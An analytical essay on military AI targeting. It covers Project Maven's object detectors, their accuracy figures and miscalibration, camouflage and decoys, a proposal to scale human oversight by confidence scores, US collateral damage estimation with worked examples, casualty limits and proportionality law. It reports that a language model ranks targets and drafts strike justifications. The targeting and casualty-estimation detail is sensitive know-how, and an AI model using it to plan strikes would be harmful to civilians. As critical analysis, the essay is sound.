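If a box scores 4 for "tank", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "background", the confidence in "tank" is e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e² + e¹), or about 84%. Lowrance and colleagues treat this number as the probability that the object is a tank. That is correct only if about 84% of boxes with this confidence contain tanks.

Early Maven algorithms judged each video frame separately. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson describes how the boxes around objects flickered on and off as the software found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. The algorithms also marked everything they could, and operators in Somalia soon stopped using them. The developers had to consider the shape of the marker too, since a solid blob could hide whatever a person was carrying on his shoulder.

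A detector also gives an object's position in the image, not on the ground. Early on, Maven's developers paired their detector with Minotaur, a US Navy and Marine Corps tool that converts image positions into ground positions, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

Even a perfect bounding box is not positive identification, because a label such as "lorry, 95%" describes a shape, not who is driving or why. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that near Barisha, Syria, in 2019, Maven correctly found a vehicle that human observers had missed, and US helicopters then attacked the three farm workers in it.

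### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to search drone video for objects. It has since produced a set of detection algorithms and the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that displays the algorithms' output alongside other intelligence. People often treat the algorithms and the platform as the same thing.

The detection algorithms search imagery for possible targets. Maven automatically finds objects such as enemy vehicles, installations and weapons stocks, according to Newsbeast's *Πόλεμος με τη συμμετοχή της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of a Reuters story. The US Army's V Corps calls Maven a "digital spotter" in DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*.

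The platform then fuses data by putting drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other material on one map. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) puts the number of feeds at about 179. Fusion can pass on mistakes unrelated to image recognition, such as the outdated intelligence that reportedly led to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

Military Times reports that Maven also recommends weapons and assembles strike packages. It also says that Claude, Anthropic's language model, which is embedded in the system, ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Manson describes a more modest role, saying that the language models were speeding up the process that leads to a decision but were not finding the targets. The two accounts could both be right if the detectors supply the candidates and Claude ranks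 them and drafts the justifications.

Ranking the detected objects doesn't correct detection errors, though. If a detector misclassifies a farm vehicle beside a headquarters as a missile launcher, a model that ranks objects by strategic importance might well put the vehicle near the top.

Manson told Hendrix that the staff developing the system counted six points in their decision cycle that involved people. With Maven, computers replaced people at three of these points, and people only supervised at a fourth. A commander still made the final decision to strike. Her reporting dates from 2023 and 2024, before the language models attracted much attention, so the division of work between people and computers may have changed since.

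In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary made Maven an official programme of record and pushed for its adoption throughout the armed forces by September. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, lists all the main services and seven kinds of combatant command among Maven's users, and notes that NATO bought its own version in 2025.

### How fast is it?

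The best-known claim about Maven's speed is that about 20 people can use it to do targeting work that once took about 2,000. This appears to come from CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study by a Georgetown University research centre of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* gives a rate of 1,000 targets per hour. According to Manson, as cited by GZERO Media (2026), the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. US Central Command says AI has cut some processes from days or hours to seconds.

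These figures measure output, not how many of the targets were real, and "process" and "probe" could mean anything from a glance at a box on a screen to a full legal review. If 20 people had to check 5,000 targets in a day, and each worked 12 hours, they would have just under three minutes per target. In Kraus's review, one officer describes rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

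The actual numbers in Ukraine were lower. With Maven's help, the 18th Airborne Corps passed as many as 70 possible targets to Ukrainian forces on some days, and 267 on its busiest day.

### Where the 60% comes from

Journalists usually quote an accuracy of 60% for Maven. The figure goes back to a Bloomberg report in early 2024, and its meaning has become vaguer with repetition. *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article, reports that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60% and fell to 30% in snow. Military Times repeated the figures in 2026 and described them as Pentagon data, but applied them to "objects" in general and gave "below 30%" for bad weather or poor visibility.

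The figure for tanks seems to be a detection rate. If so, it doesn't measure how many tractors Maven mislabels as tanks. The only indication of how often Maven raises false alarms is rougher and older. Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's detections were incorrect during its early use in Somalia, which would mean a precision below 50%.

Defense One (2017) reported on a trial in the Middle East in which Maven searched video from a small ScanEagle drone. It identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% after just over a week and several software updates. The 2024 figure of 60% does not show that Maven had got worse since then, because recognising a tank in several kinds of imagery is a different test from finding a car in drone video.

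The Pentagon does not seem to have published a newer figure, so Maven's supporters have no better one to cite. But 60% is probably a poor guide to the system that US forces used in Iran, because image recognition has improved since 2024 and Maven's developers have had two more years of data.

How soldiers and software work together matters more than how they compare. Suppose that the soldiers' 84% and Maven's 60% are both detection rates, and that the two tend to miss different tanks. If a soldier and Maven each searched the same images for 100 tanks, they would find about 94 between them. If the soldier looked only at the objects Maven had flagged, they would find at most 60. The second arrangement saves the most staff because people don't have to look at most of the images.

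### New places, new seasons

A detector uses any features of the training images that reduce its penalty, and these may include the background. If every tank in those images stands on sand, the network can learn to recognise tanks partly by their contrast with sand. If it then misses a tank on other ground because that contrast is absent, the error results from distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is applied to.

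*Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven models had a success rate of 70% in Afghanistan, where the background was mostly dry, yellowish soil, but only 30% in the Philippines, where they had to pick out people against dense jungle. The review does not say how success was measured, but the drop is too large for scoring details to explain.

Classifiers can also fail because of the season or the target's condition. Manson says that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the algorithms were not adapted to snow or even to tanks. They also struggled with tanks that had lost their turrets. Missing a wrecked tank does no harm, but reporting it as a working one can lead users to waste a missile.

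The sensor's condition can change too. Manson told Hendrix about camera-carrying drone boats whose algorithms sometimes lost track of a vessel when sea spray hit the lens. Tests on photographs taken through a clean lens would not have revealed this problem.

Maven's developers knew from the start that its algorithm might perform worse in a new location. A Pentagon general quoted by IBTimes UK on the first deployments said that a new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or animals that had not appeared in the training videos. He considered the first five days there important for adjusting the algorithm.

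Adjusting classifiers to new conditions can work well. Performance in the ScanEagle trial rose by 20 percentage points in little more than a week. In Ukraine, US staff gathered more satellite images, asked Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms, retrained the classifiers overnight, and used the long column of Russian tanks outside Kyiv as training material. By May 2022 they were regularly passing on possible targets.

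So distribution shift is often a temporary fault, but someone has to collect and label images from the new place before the detector works there, and an army may be shooting from the first day. Conditions in the same place also change with the seasons. A model tuned to detect tanks on snow in February will have to detect them on mud in March. Users would need to know which conditions the current version covers, and ideally the software would warn them when an image falls outside those conditions.

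A detector's flags can become less reliable when targets become rarer, even if the images look the same. Manson reports an argument that the US military could accept weaker algorithms in a war at sea, because civilian ships would have had time to leave and everything in a given area would be hostile. Manson adds that the US would also have to be careful of its own vessels. The argument depends on the base rate, which here is the share of vessels that are enemy warships. Suppose a detector flags 60% of enemy warships and wrongly flags 20% of civilian vessels. If 90% of vessels are enemy warships and the rest are civilian, about 96% of its flags are right. If the merchant ships have not left and only 5% of vessels are enemy warships, about 14% are right. A commander who relied on this detector would therefore be relying on the assumption that the civilians had gone.

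### Camouflage and decoys

An enemy can create distribution shift on purpose. Camouflage makes a real target look less like the training examples, so the classifier is more likely to miss it, while decoys that resemble those examples cause false alarms.

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets on his front because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it suits large offensives where vehicles move in the open. He makes such systems, so he has no obvious reason to play down their performance, but his figure is an impression from the field, not a measurement.

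Ordinary test results can overstate how many objects a detector finds, because the people who label a test set can only draw boxes around objects they can see. Suppose an area contains 100 tanks, the labellers notice 60 of them, and the detector finds 54 of those 60 and none of the rest. Its reported detection rate is 90%, but it has found only 54% of the tanks. For a fair test, the testers need to know where the tanks are without relying on the images, as they would in an exercise where they parked and hid the tanks themselves.

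Decoys exploit the fact that the detector has learned a shape. In the first of the 18th Airborne Corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, in late 2020, teams used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to identify an inflatable tank in the open, according to Army Times. That was a success for the exercise, but in a war, an enemy would put out inflatable tanks so that algorithms would flag them.

Adding pictures of known decoys to the training data helps until the enemy changes the decoys. Comparing data from several sensors is a more lasting defence, because an object that looks like a tank in a camera image may not be as hot as a tank or move like one. Opponents can also try to cause errors with patterns that would not mislead a person, or tamper with the system itself. Lowrance and colleagues mention spoofing and hacking among the reasons commanders might not trust such systems.

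A strike on a decoy mostly wastes munitions, though it may kill someone nearby. Concealment can be worse for civilians. If an enemy hides launchers in ordinary lorries and the army responds by lowering the detector's threshold for flagging lorries, the detector will find more launchers but also flag many more lorries driven by civilians.

### Confident about the unfamiliar

A detector that uses softmax can give a wrong class high confidence when it processes an image of something new, because softmax divides 100% among the classes it has. Suppose that an image shows a combine harvester and the only classes are "tank", "lorry" and "background". If the harvester scores 3 for "tank" and 0 for each of the others, the confidence in "tank" is 20.1 ÷ 22.1, or 91%. The aircraft network whose only classes were "hostile" and "civilian" had the same defect. Some detectors score each class separately,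 so all the scores can be low, but a harvester may still get a high score.

Training can also inflate confidence. The penalty for a correctly labelled image keeps shrinking as the confidence approaches 100%, so the software may keep increasing the scores after the labels are right. If the scores of 4, 2 and 1 in the first example double to 8, 4 and 2, the confidence in "tank" rises from 84% to 98%, although the image contains no more evidence than before.

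In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force said that an experimental targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, according to Military Times. "It was confidently wrong," he said, blaming the training data instead of the algorithm. The training data is a fair explanation for the errors but a weaker one for the high confidence, since a more useful system given the wrong training data would have produced low confidence scores.

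This was one experimental program, and the published account does not explain how the Air Force calculated either percentage, so it is not evidence that Maven has a 65-point gap. But it shows that a large gap can go unnoticed until somebody tests the system in the field.

### What an average hides

Overall accuracy depends mostly on the classes that are common in the test. In this invented test, the detector labels 1,000 vehicles:

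| Class | Vehicles | Correctly labelled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Tank | 90 | 72 | 80% |
| Ambulance | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Total | 1,000 | 929 | about 93% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise 93% accuracy, and overall accuracy would fall only to 92.7% if the detector missed every ambulance. The average would be 65% if each class had equal weight. That is a better warning, but a commander about to fire near a hospital needs the accuracy for ambulances.

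That figure is also the least certain, because the test included only ten ambulances. Two correct out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy between about 3% and 56%. Rare classes usually have few training images too, so the detector tends to be least accurate on the classes for which the test measures accuracy least precisely.

A simple accuracy score counts every mistake equally, though some matter more than others. Lowrance and colleagues point out that confusing two Russian tanks, a T-72 and a T-90, is relatively minor, but confusing an ambulance with an army lorry is not. Manson says that at sea the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and might be good enough to show that something was there without identifying the ship. Their accuracy would look much better if finding any ship counted as correct than if they had to identify the right one.

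The 60% and 84% figures at least concern a single class, tanks. Performance on tanks could be better or worse than a general figure for "objects", and the general figure could be almost useless for predicting performance on school buses.

### When 90% means 60%

Suppose a detector marks 100 objects as tanks, each with 90% confidence, and analysts later establish that 60 of them were tanks. If the detector were well calibrated, about 90 would have been tanks. Its users expected about 10 false detections and got 40.

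Under the earlier formula, with a wrong attack nine times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold for attacking was 90%. An officer who believed the detector would be exactly at that threshold. The expected loss would be the same for attacking all 100 objects (10 × 9 = 90) as for leaving them all alone (90 × 1 = 90). With the true figures, attacking has an expected loss of 40 × 9 = 360, six times the loss of 60 × 1 = 60 from holding fire.

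The obvious repair is to relabel the scores, so that the screen shows 60% whenever the network puts out 90%. Engineers call this recalibration, and it works as long as conditions stay the same. But suppose the 100 detections came from two kinds of image:

| Images | Detections marked 90% | Actually tanks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training images | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Snow | 50 | 15 | 30% |
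| Total | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The new label of 60% is right on average but not for any individual image, so it makes officers too cautious on bare ground and far too confident in snow. If heavier snowfall then raises the share of snowy images to 80 in 100, only 42 of the 100 detections will be right, and 60% will be too high even on average. To correct this, someone would have to recalibrate the score separately for snow, using snowy images whose contents they had verified.

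### Letting confidence decide what people check

In a paper hosted by West Point, Lowrance and colleagues at the US Army War College propose using the confidence score to decide how much human checking a target gets. In a war against a large army, they argue, AI might quickly find thousands of possible targets. If analysts had to inspect every one, targets might move or open fire while waiting in the queue.

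Their solution is a fuzzy-logic controller with two main inputs. One is the detector's confidence, and the other is the commander's risk tolerance, which the commander sets with a dial. The controller works as follows:

1. It translates each input into "low", "moderate" and "high". An input can belong partly to two of these, so a value of 33 out of 100 is half low and half moderate, and 66 is half moderate and half high.
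2. It applies nine if-then rules, one for each combination. Low confidence and low risk tolerance call for maximum human involvement, and high confidence and high tolerance call for the minimum.
3. It weights each rule by how well the inputs fit it. With a tolerance of 33 and a confidence of 66, four rules apply and each gets a weight of a quarter.
4. It averages the results on a scale from 0 to 1. Below 0.25 the target gets minimum oversight, above 0.75 maximum, and in between moderate.

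Under maximum oversight, a person verifies the output of every step. Under minimum oversight, AI detects the target, chooses the weapon and assesses the risk of unintended harm, and a person sees the case only at final authorisation. Moderate oversight is similar to the minimum, but a person must step in if the confidence or the risk assessment does not meet a strict threshold.

The partial memberships avoid the hard cut-offs of a decision tree, but they don't correct a wrong confidence score. In the example, 15 of the 50 snowy detections are tanks. All 50 are scored at 90%, which counts as "high", so a commander with a high risk tolerance will get minimum oversight for all of them. An accurate score of 30% would have counted as slightly more "low" than "moderate", and the controller would have required more checking. The design therefore gives the least human checking to the mistakes the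 detector makes with the most confidence.

The dial can make this worse. Lowrance and colleagues expect commanders to accept more risk in high-intensity battle, and they expect a sophisticated enemy to conceal its equipment. The commander would then turn the dial towards less checking just when the images least resembled the training data.

The paper's main safeguard is that a human always authorises the strike. This matters, but under minimum oversight the authorising officer is reviewing AI-prepared information and recommendations about a target that no analyst has examined. With the 100 detections above, the officer would have to find 40 false targets when the scores would lead them to expect about 10. The paper also recommends that analysts spot-check raw imagery for missed targets, because an object that the classifier misses has no box and therefore no confidence score.

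Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge distribution shift, giving the example of a classifier trained on summer images of exposed targets that then has to find partly hidden ones in winter. They recommend that engineers keep collecting data and retraining, and that commanders learn how the system performs in similar conditions. That is good advice, but the controller they describe doesn't take the season or the system's record in similar conditions as inputs. They say more inputs could be added, and these two would be the ones to start with. They report no experiment, so nobody knows how many errors the controller would let through.

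They also suggest that a later version might learn its own rules from rewards and penalties based on whether a human had to correct its past decisions. This could entrench the problem. If no analyst checks the confident detections, few of them will be corrected, and the controller will be rewarded as if they were right.

If there are more detections than analysts can check, armies need some way to divide the analysts' time, and confidence scores would be a sensible basis if they were calibrated. Armies can test calibration with a small sample. If analysts checked 50 random detections marked 90% against better imagery, they would expect about 5 mistakes from a calibrated detector and about 20 from the detector in the example. They would need separate samples for snow, jungle and each type of sensor, and would have to repeat the test whenever the front moved or the weather changed.

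## How are expected civilian deaths calculated, and how certain must a commander be?

When a detector correctly finds a tank parked beside a block of flats, the commander still needs a collateral damage estimate to decide whether to bomb it. US forces have a standard method for producing one, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes in detail. A classified successor has since replaced that document, so some details may have changed. Analysts can use the method with printed tables, though software now automates much of the work.

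### Five levels of analysis

The method relies on a "collateral effects radius", the distance from a weapon beyond which the risk to civilians counts as acceptable. The radius includes the reach of the explosion and the weapon's likely error. The target's coordinates may be slightly wrong, and the weapon may miss them. For each kind of error, engineers find the radius that contains 90% of cases, and they combine the two:

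total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

If the two errors are 6 and 8 metres, the total is 10 metres.

An analyst draws the radius around the target and looks for civilian buildings or people inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. If there are some, the analyst moves to the next level, which generally has a smaller radius but puts more restrictions on the attack.

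| Level | What the analyst considers | Restrictions if the result is "low" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly any conventional weapon in the US inventory | None |
| 2 | Precision-guided weapons in general | Type of weapon |
| 3 | A particular weapon and fuze | Weapon and fuze |
| 4 | Usually a bomb that explodes underground or inside the target | Weapon, fuze and sometimes direction of attack |
| 5 | The number of civilians who will be hurt | All of these, and sometimes the time of day |

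At levels 1 to 3, the acceptable risk is a less than 10% chance that an unprotected person standing on open, rolling ground in a summer uniform will be seriously wounded. At level 4, civilians are assumed to be indoors, where the main danger is a collapsing building, and the acceptable risk is less than 1% structural damage from blast. The Joint Chiefs of Staff admit that nobody has worked out the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although troops have seen it injure people.

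The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing on an earlier version, lists the casualties for levels 1 to 4 as "NO". This is a simplification, because "low" risk means risk below a threshold, not zero. If ten people stood just outside the radius, each with an independent 10% chance of a serious wound, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was seriously hurt. The real risk is usually much smaller, because most people are further away and the tables round the radii up.

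### A worked example

Only level 5 produces a number of people. The formula is:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people per 1,000 square feet comes from a table that lists building types, such as slum housing, schools and restaurants, with separate columns for day, night and special events. Each regional command fills in its own figures. The published version has no figures, so the densities below are invented.

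The casualty factor is the share of people in the affected area whom the analyst expects to be hurt, and it can only be 1 or 0.25. For a building near a guided bomb that explodes underground or inside its target, the factor is 1 if any part of the building lies within the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches the building.

Suppose the target is an armed group's headquarters. A three-storey block of flats next door measures 50 by 40 feet, so it has 6,000 square feet of floor. The radius covers half of the block, and the inner half of the radius just touches its wall. A single-storey shop of 1,000 square feet lies entirely in the outer half.

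| Building and time | Affected square feet | People per 1,000 square feet | Casualty factor | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flats, day | 3,000 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Shop, day | 1,000 | 8 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Flats, night | 3,000 | 6 | 1 | 18 |
| Shop, night | 1,000 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The totals are 11 by day and 18 by night. The analyst compares them with the "casualty cutoff value", a limit set in the rules for the operation. If the limit is 15, the strike is rated "low" with the restriction "day attack only". If the limit is 10, both totals exceed it and the strike is rated "high". A strike rated "high" needs approval from the defence secretary or the president, unless they have delegated that power.

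The estimate counts casualties, both injured and killed. Calculating expected deaths would require multiplying it by the probability that a casualty dies, which the method doesn't do. If that probability were one in three, the daytime strike would be expected to kill three or four people. People often describe the limit as a number of deaths, but on the same assumption, a limit of 15 deaths would allow 45 casualties rather than 15.

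Small changes in the inputs can change the estimate a great deal. If the aimpoint moved a few feet, so that the inner half of the radius no longer touched the flats, their factor would drop to 0.25 and the night estimate would fall from 18 to 5. If displaced relatives had doubled the number of people in the flats, the night estimate should be 36 rather than 18. Halving the density because half the district has fled may be right on average but wrong for a particular house, which may be empty or hold three families.

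Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting in Iraq in 2003, told Defense Daily, a trade publication, that his team used old census figures. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to use better information from the ground when they have it, and warn analysts never to present the estimate as a precise casualty count.

When a target may soon disappear, aircrew or a forward observer can make a "field" estimate and report it by voice. The instruction calls this a degraded mode that carries increased risk and normally rules out the level 4 analysis. So the estimate may be roughest when the commander has the least time to question it.

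### What the estimate leaves out

The method does not count people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. It also assumes the weapon works as designed. It requires no estimate for tank guns, or for most guns and small rockets fired from aircraft, because their danger depends more on where the rounds land than on the size of the explosion.

The method also leaves out secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off stored ammunition. On 17 March 2017, US forces bombed two snipers on the second floor of a building in Mosul, Iraq. The bomb had a delayed fuze, which the method treats as a way of reducing harm. According to the US investigation reported by Defense Daily, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were there.

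The largest omission is probably the risk of misidentification. The analyst first checks only that someone has positively identified the target, and the rest of the calculation assumes that the target is certainly military. According to a footnote in the military's own instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

Suppose that a car with four men in it is on an empty road, and that the analyst expects a strike to harm no one outside the car. The commander would see a casualty estimate of zero. But if there is a 20% chance that all four men are civilians, a strike that kills everyone in the car has an expected toll of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 civilians. If the identification came from a detector whose flags are right only 60% of the time, and nobody checked it, the expected toll would be 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 civilians, and the commander would still see an estimate of zero.

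A casualty figure also does not include damage to homes, water pipes or power lines. Other parts of the method identify some of these objects, but damaging them does not raise the number that the commander compares with the limit.

### Do the estimates match the deaths?

No one seems to have published a comparison of estimated and counted deaths across a large number of US strikes. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that its process was rigorous and regularly updated. A spokesman said it was generally not practical to produce statistics on how well one tool reduced civilian casualties, because so many other factors affect the result.

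Larry Lewis, who helped write a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed. He said such statistics were practical and necessary, given the differences he and others had observed between predicted and actual harm. Garlasco said nobody checked the predicted deaths against the actual ones, because US forces had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. He had investigated airstrikes in hostile areas for the United Nations and thought the Pentagon could do the same.

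The spokesman is right that a total would mix several causes, but investigators could separate them by recording for each strike whether the target was correct, whether the weapon worked, how many people were in each building and how many of them were hurt. These records would show whether the density table or the casualty factor was wrong. Defense Daily also reports an argument that should appeal to commanders, which is that if the estimates turn out to be too high, correcting them would let forces carry out strikes they now reject without good reason.

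The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the method "conservative", which suggests that it should overestimate harm more often than it underestimates it. Rounding up the radii raises the estimate, while ignoring passers-by and secondary explosions lowers it. Without counts, nobody outside the military can tell which effect is larger. In the Mosul case, Defense Daily reports conflicting accounts of whether the warnings before the strike indicated a high risk to civilians, but gives no numerical estimate to compare with the 100 deaths.

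When strikes must stay under a casualty limit, the estimates for approved strikes can also be too low on average, even if the method is accurate on average across all proposed strikes. Suppose that 100 proposed strikes would each hurt 10 civilians and another 100 would each hurt 20. Half the estimates in each group are 10 too high, and half are 10 too low. With a limit of 15 per strike, commanders approve the 50 strikes in the first group with an estimate of 0 and the 50 in the second group with an estimate of 10. They expect 500 casualties and cause 1,500. They rejected the strikes with overestimates, which would have balanced the underestimates. A check of the method therefore has to compare estimates with actual casualties for the approved strikes.

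### Where the limits came from

On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a US drone crew found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Peter Gersten, who ran the drone cell, told Defense Daily that a military lawyer stopped the strike because four people around Omar might have been civilians. Gersten believed they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and US forces never caught him. Participants at a conference some months later proposed agreeing on limits on expected civilian deaths in advance, so that a commander with a limit of six could attack despite four possible civilians without arguing with a lawyer.

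So the limit began partly as a way to let commanders strike, although people now usually discuss it as a restraint. It was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the later war against Islamic State, it varied with the target. Gersten said it was typically zero for a low-level commander but would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. The Pentagon dropped the limits from its doctrine in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful.

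For junior targets, the figures reported for Gaza are much higher. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the Israeli army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative marked by Lavender, the system that scored people as suspected fighters. They said the army had several times authorised more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) also cites a New York Times investigation which concluded that Israel had loosened its rules for bombing Hamas fighters and killed many more civilians as a result.

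The IDF also told the Guardian that its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, and that it does not strike when the harm would be excessive. This does not directly answer the claim about numbers, because an army can assess each strike separately and still set a ceiling on expected civilian deaths below which officers rarely refuse a strike.

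If the reported figures are right, misidentification makes the ratio of civilians to fighters killed worse than the ceiling implies. With a ceiling of 15 bystanders per strike, 100 strikes on junior operatives could be expected to kill up to 1,500 bystanders. If 10% of the names were wrong, as the officers estimated, the strikes would also kill 10 wrongly identified men and at most 90 fighters, or nearly 17 civilians for each fighter. Many strikes may have killed far fewer people than the ceiling allowed, but no casualty estimate would include those 10 men.

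### What the law compares

The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and property damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This wording comes from the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

Neither side of the comparison has an agreed unit. On the civilian side, someone would have to decide how many injuries equal one death and how to count a ruined water supply. On the military side, killing a commander might delay an attack by a month, or a more capable deputy might replace him. Even if both sides had units, the law provides no way to convert one into the other. The estimate of 11 casualties for the daytime strike covers only part of the civilian side and doesn't settle whether 11 is excessive.

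The proportionality rule concerns what a reasonable commander would have expected at the time, not how the strike turned out. The investigator of the Mosul strike wrote that the general would not have approved the strike had he known about the civilians. Defense Daily concludes that the protocol would not have made the strike illegal. That may be right about proportionality, but it leaves out the separate duty of precaution.

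Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians. They must also cancel a strike if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Without the duty to verify, a commander could make almost any strike lawful by finding out less. In Mosul, bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, so anyone reviewing the strike's legality would have to ask whether US forces could have waited or looked in some other way.

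The duty also applies when the expected harm is proportionate. A limit of 20 expected casualties would allow both the daytime strike in the example, with 11, and the night-time strike, with 18. If the military advantage is the same and waiting until morning is feasible, precaution still requires the daytime strike, but a casualty limit does not. During US patrols over northern Iraq before the 2003 invasion, David Deptula, then a US Air Force commander, used 500-pound bombs filled with cement to attack missile systems parked beside mosques. This reduced the harm in a way that a casualty limit would not have required.

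### How much doubt is allowed?

Under the same protocol, attackers must treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt". A similar presumption protects objects that normally have civilian uses, such as homes and schools. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its procedures contain some comparable rules. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require analysts to count human shields as protected if it is unclear whether they are there willingly. The Joint Staff briefing puts buildings whose function is unknown on the list of objects to avoid.

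The protocol does not say how much doubt triggers the presumption. If any doubt were enough, armies could hardly attack anyone, since identification is never certain. If the presumption applied only when a person was more likely than not to be a civilian, a commander could attack four people while expecting one or two of them to be civilians.

Some policies describe the required certainty only in general terms. The Joint Staff's 2009 briefing defines positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that the target is a legitimate military one. The 2015 instruction defines it by the methods used, such as visual recognition or electronic sensors. It gives no degree of certainty and leaves the requirements to each regional command. For strikes outside active war zones, a 2013 policy under President Obama required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt.

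None of these phrases has an official percentage. If "near certainty" meant 95% and "reasonable certainty" 75%, the checkpoint formula would imply that a wrong attack is 19 times as bad as a missed threat under the first standard, but only three times as bad under the second. Two officers using the same phrase could differ by that much. Even 95% certainty that no civilian will be hurt means about five strikes in every 100 will hurt a civilian. If the two certainties in the Obama policy were independent and each was 95%, both would hold in only about 90% of strikes.

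These standards are policy and can be stricter than the law. Deptula pointed out to Defense Daily that a commander can lawfully attack even when nearly certain that civilians will die, if the harm is not excessive. He thought the zero limit used against Islamic State had backfired because it gave the group more time to commit atrocities. He may be right, but testing this would require estimating how much the limit prolonged the campaign and how many people died as a result.

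### Should there be a number?

Supporters of numerical limits want similar cases to get similar treatment. Without a limit, one officer may approve a strike with 18 expected casualties while another refuses it, and neither has to tell a superior. A limit also leaves a record. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that a limit forces commanders to discuss, before a campaign begins, what level of harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, director of Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians.

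Woods may be right, but the effect of the limit is hard to separate from the effect of the commanders who set it. A general who sets a limit of one probably also tells his staff in other ways to be careful. Comparing civilian deaths before and after a change in the limit would help only if the fighting had stayed much the same.

Dorsey argues that computed estimates and casualty limits encourage commanders to treat proportionality as arithmetic, when the law requires judgement based on context and ethical reasoning. Decision aids could make this worse by producing more estimates faster and making them look precise. A strike might then seem justified by its estimate and still be unlawful. Critics of the limits also point to anchoring, the tendency of later judgements to stay close to the first number seen. If the limit is 20 civilian deaths, an estimate of 18 can look acceptable to an officer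 who might have found it appalling without a limit.

Anchoring also works in the other direction, since a limit of zero makes a commander see even one expected casualty as something to explain to a superior. Without a limit, the commander would still have a number to consider, the estimate of 18. Researchers could measure the effect by giving officers the same invented strike with a limit of 5, a limit of 20 or no limit, and comparing how many approve it and what reasons they give.

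The objection that a limit displaces judgement is strongest when people treat the limit as permission. A strike expected to hurt three civilians to destroy one lorry may be unlawful even though three is far below 15, while one expected to hurt 20 may be lawful if it stops an attack on a town. Officially, the US limit only decided who had to approve a strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the estimate should not be the sole reason for delaying an attack on a lawful target. CICDE (2014), the French forces' joint doctrine centre, calls its method a decision-support tool "rather than a restrictive framework".

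Practice may have been looser than that. Gersten told Defense Daily that when he asked to exceed the limit, sometimes by phoning the head of US Central Command at night, the answer was yes "100 times out of 100". If that is literally true, the review stopped none of the strikes he proposed and gave civilians little protection. It may still have deterred him from proposing some strikes, since he would probably not have woken a four-star general for one he expected to be refused.

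Garlasco makes the more basic objection that there is little point in comparing an estimate with a limit if nobody can trust the estimate. This is a reason not to treat the limit as permission, but it is also a reason to keep the numbers, because nobody can check whether a commander who had "reasonable certainty" was well calibrated. If commanders have to write down 80%, or an expected 11 casualties with a plausible range of 4 to 30, investigators can compare a hundred such statements with what happened. Requiring a number is therefore much easier to justify if it goes to reviewers who sometimes reject strikes, and if someone counts the dead afterwards.

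## Do people rely too much or too little on the machine's advice?

A casualty estimate or a target nomination affects a strike only if the officer who reads it believes it. Lawyers who write about decision aids mostly worry about automation bias. Algorithm aversion can also do harm, since an officer who rejects the advice may attack people the aid correctly marked as civilians. Researchers have tested both tendencies in experiments, mostly with civilian participants. The results seem to depend a lot on whether participants could check the advice themselves.

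### How much reliance would be right?

Suppose an analyst and an aid each label an aircraft "friendly" or "enemy", and they disagree. If they make mistakes independently, and each is equally accurate on both kinds of aircraft, the probability that the aid is right is

a × (1 − h) ÷ [a × (1 − h) + h × (1 − a)]

where a is the aid's accuracy and h is the analyst's. An analyst who is right 77% of the time should expect an aid with 90% accuracy to be right in 73% of their disagreements. If the aid's accuracy is only 60%, it will be right in 31% of them, and the analyst should usually keep his own answer.
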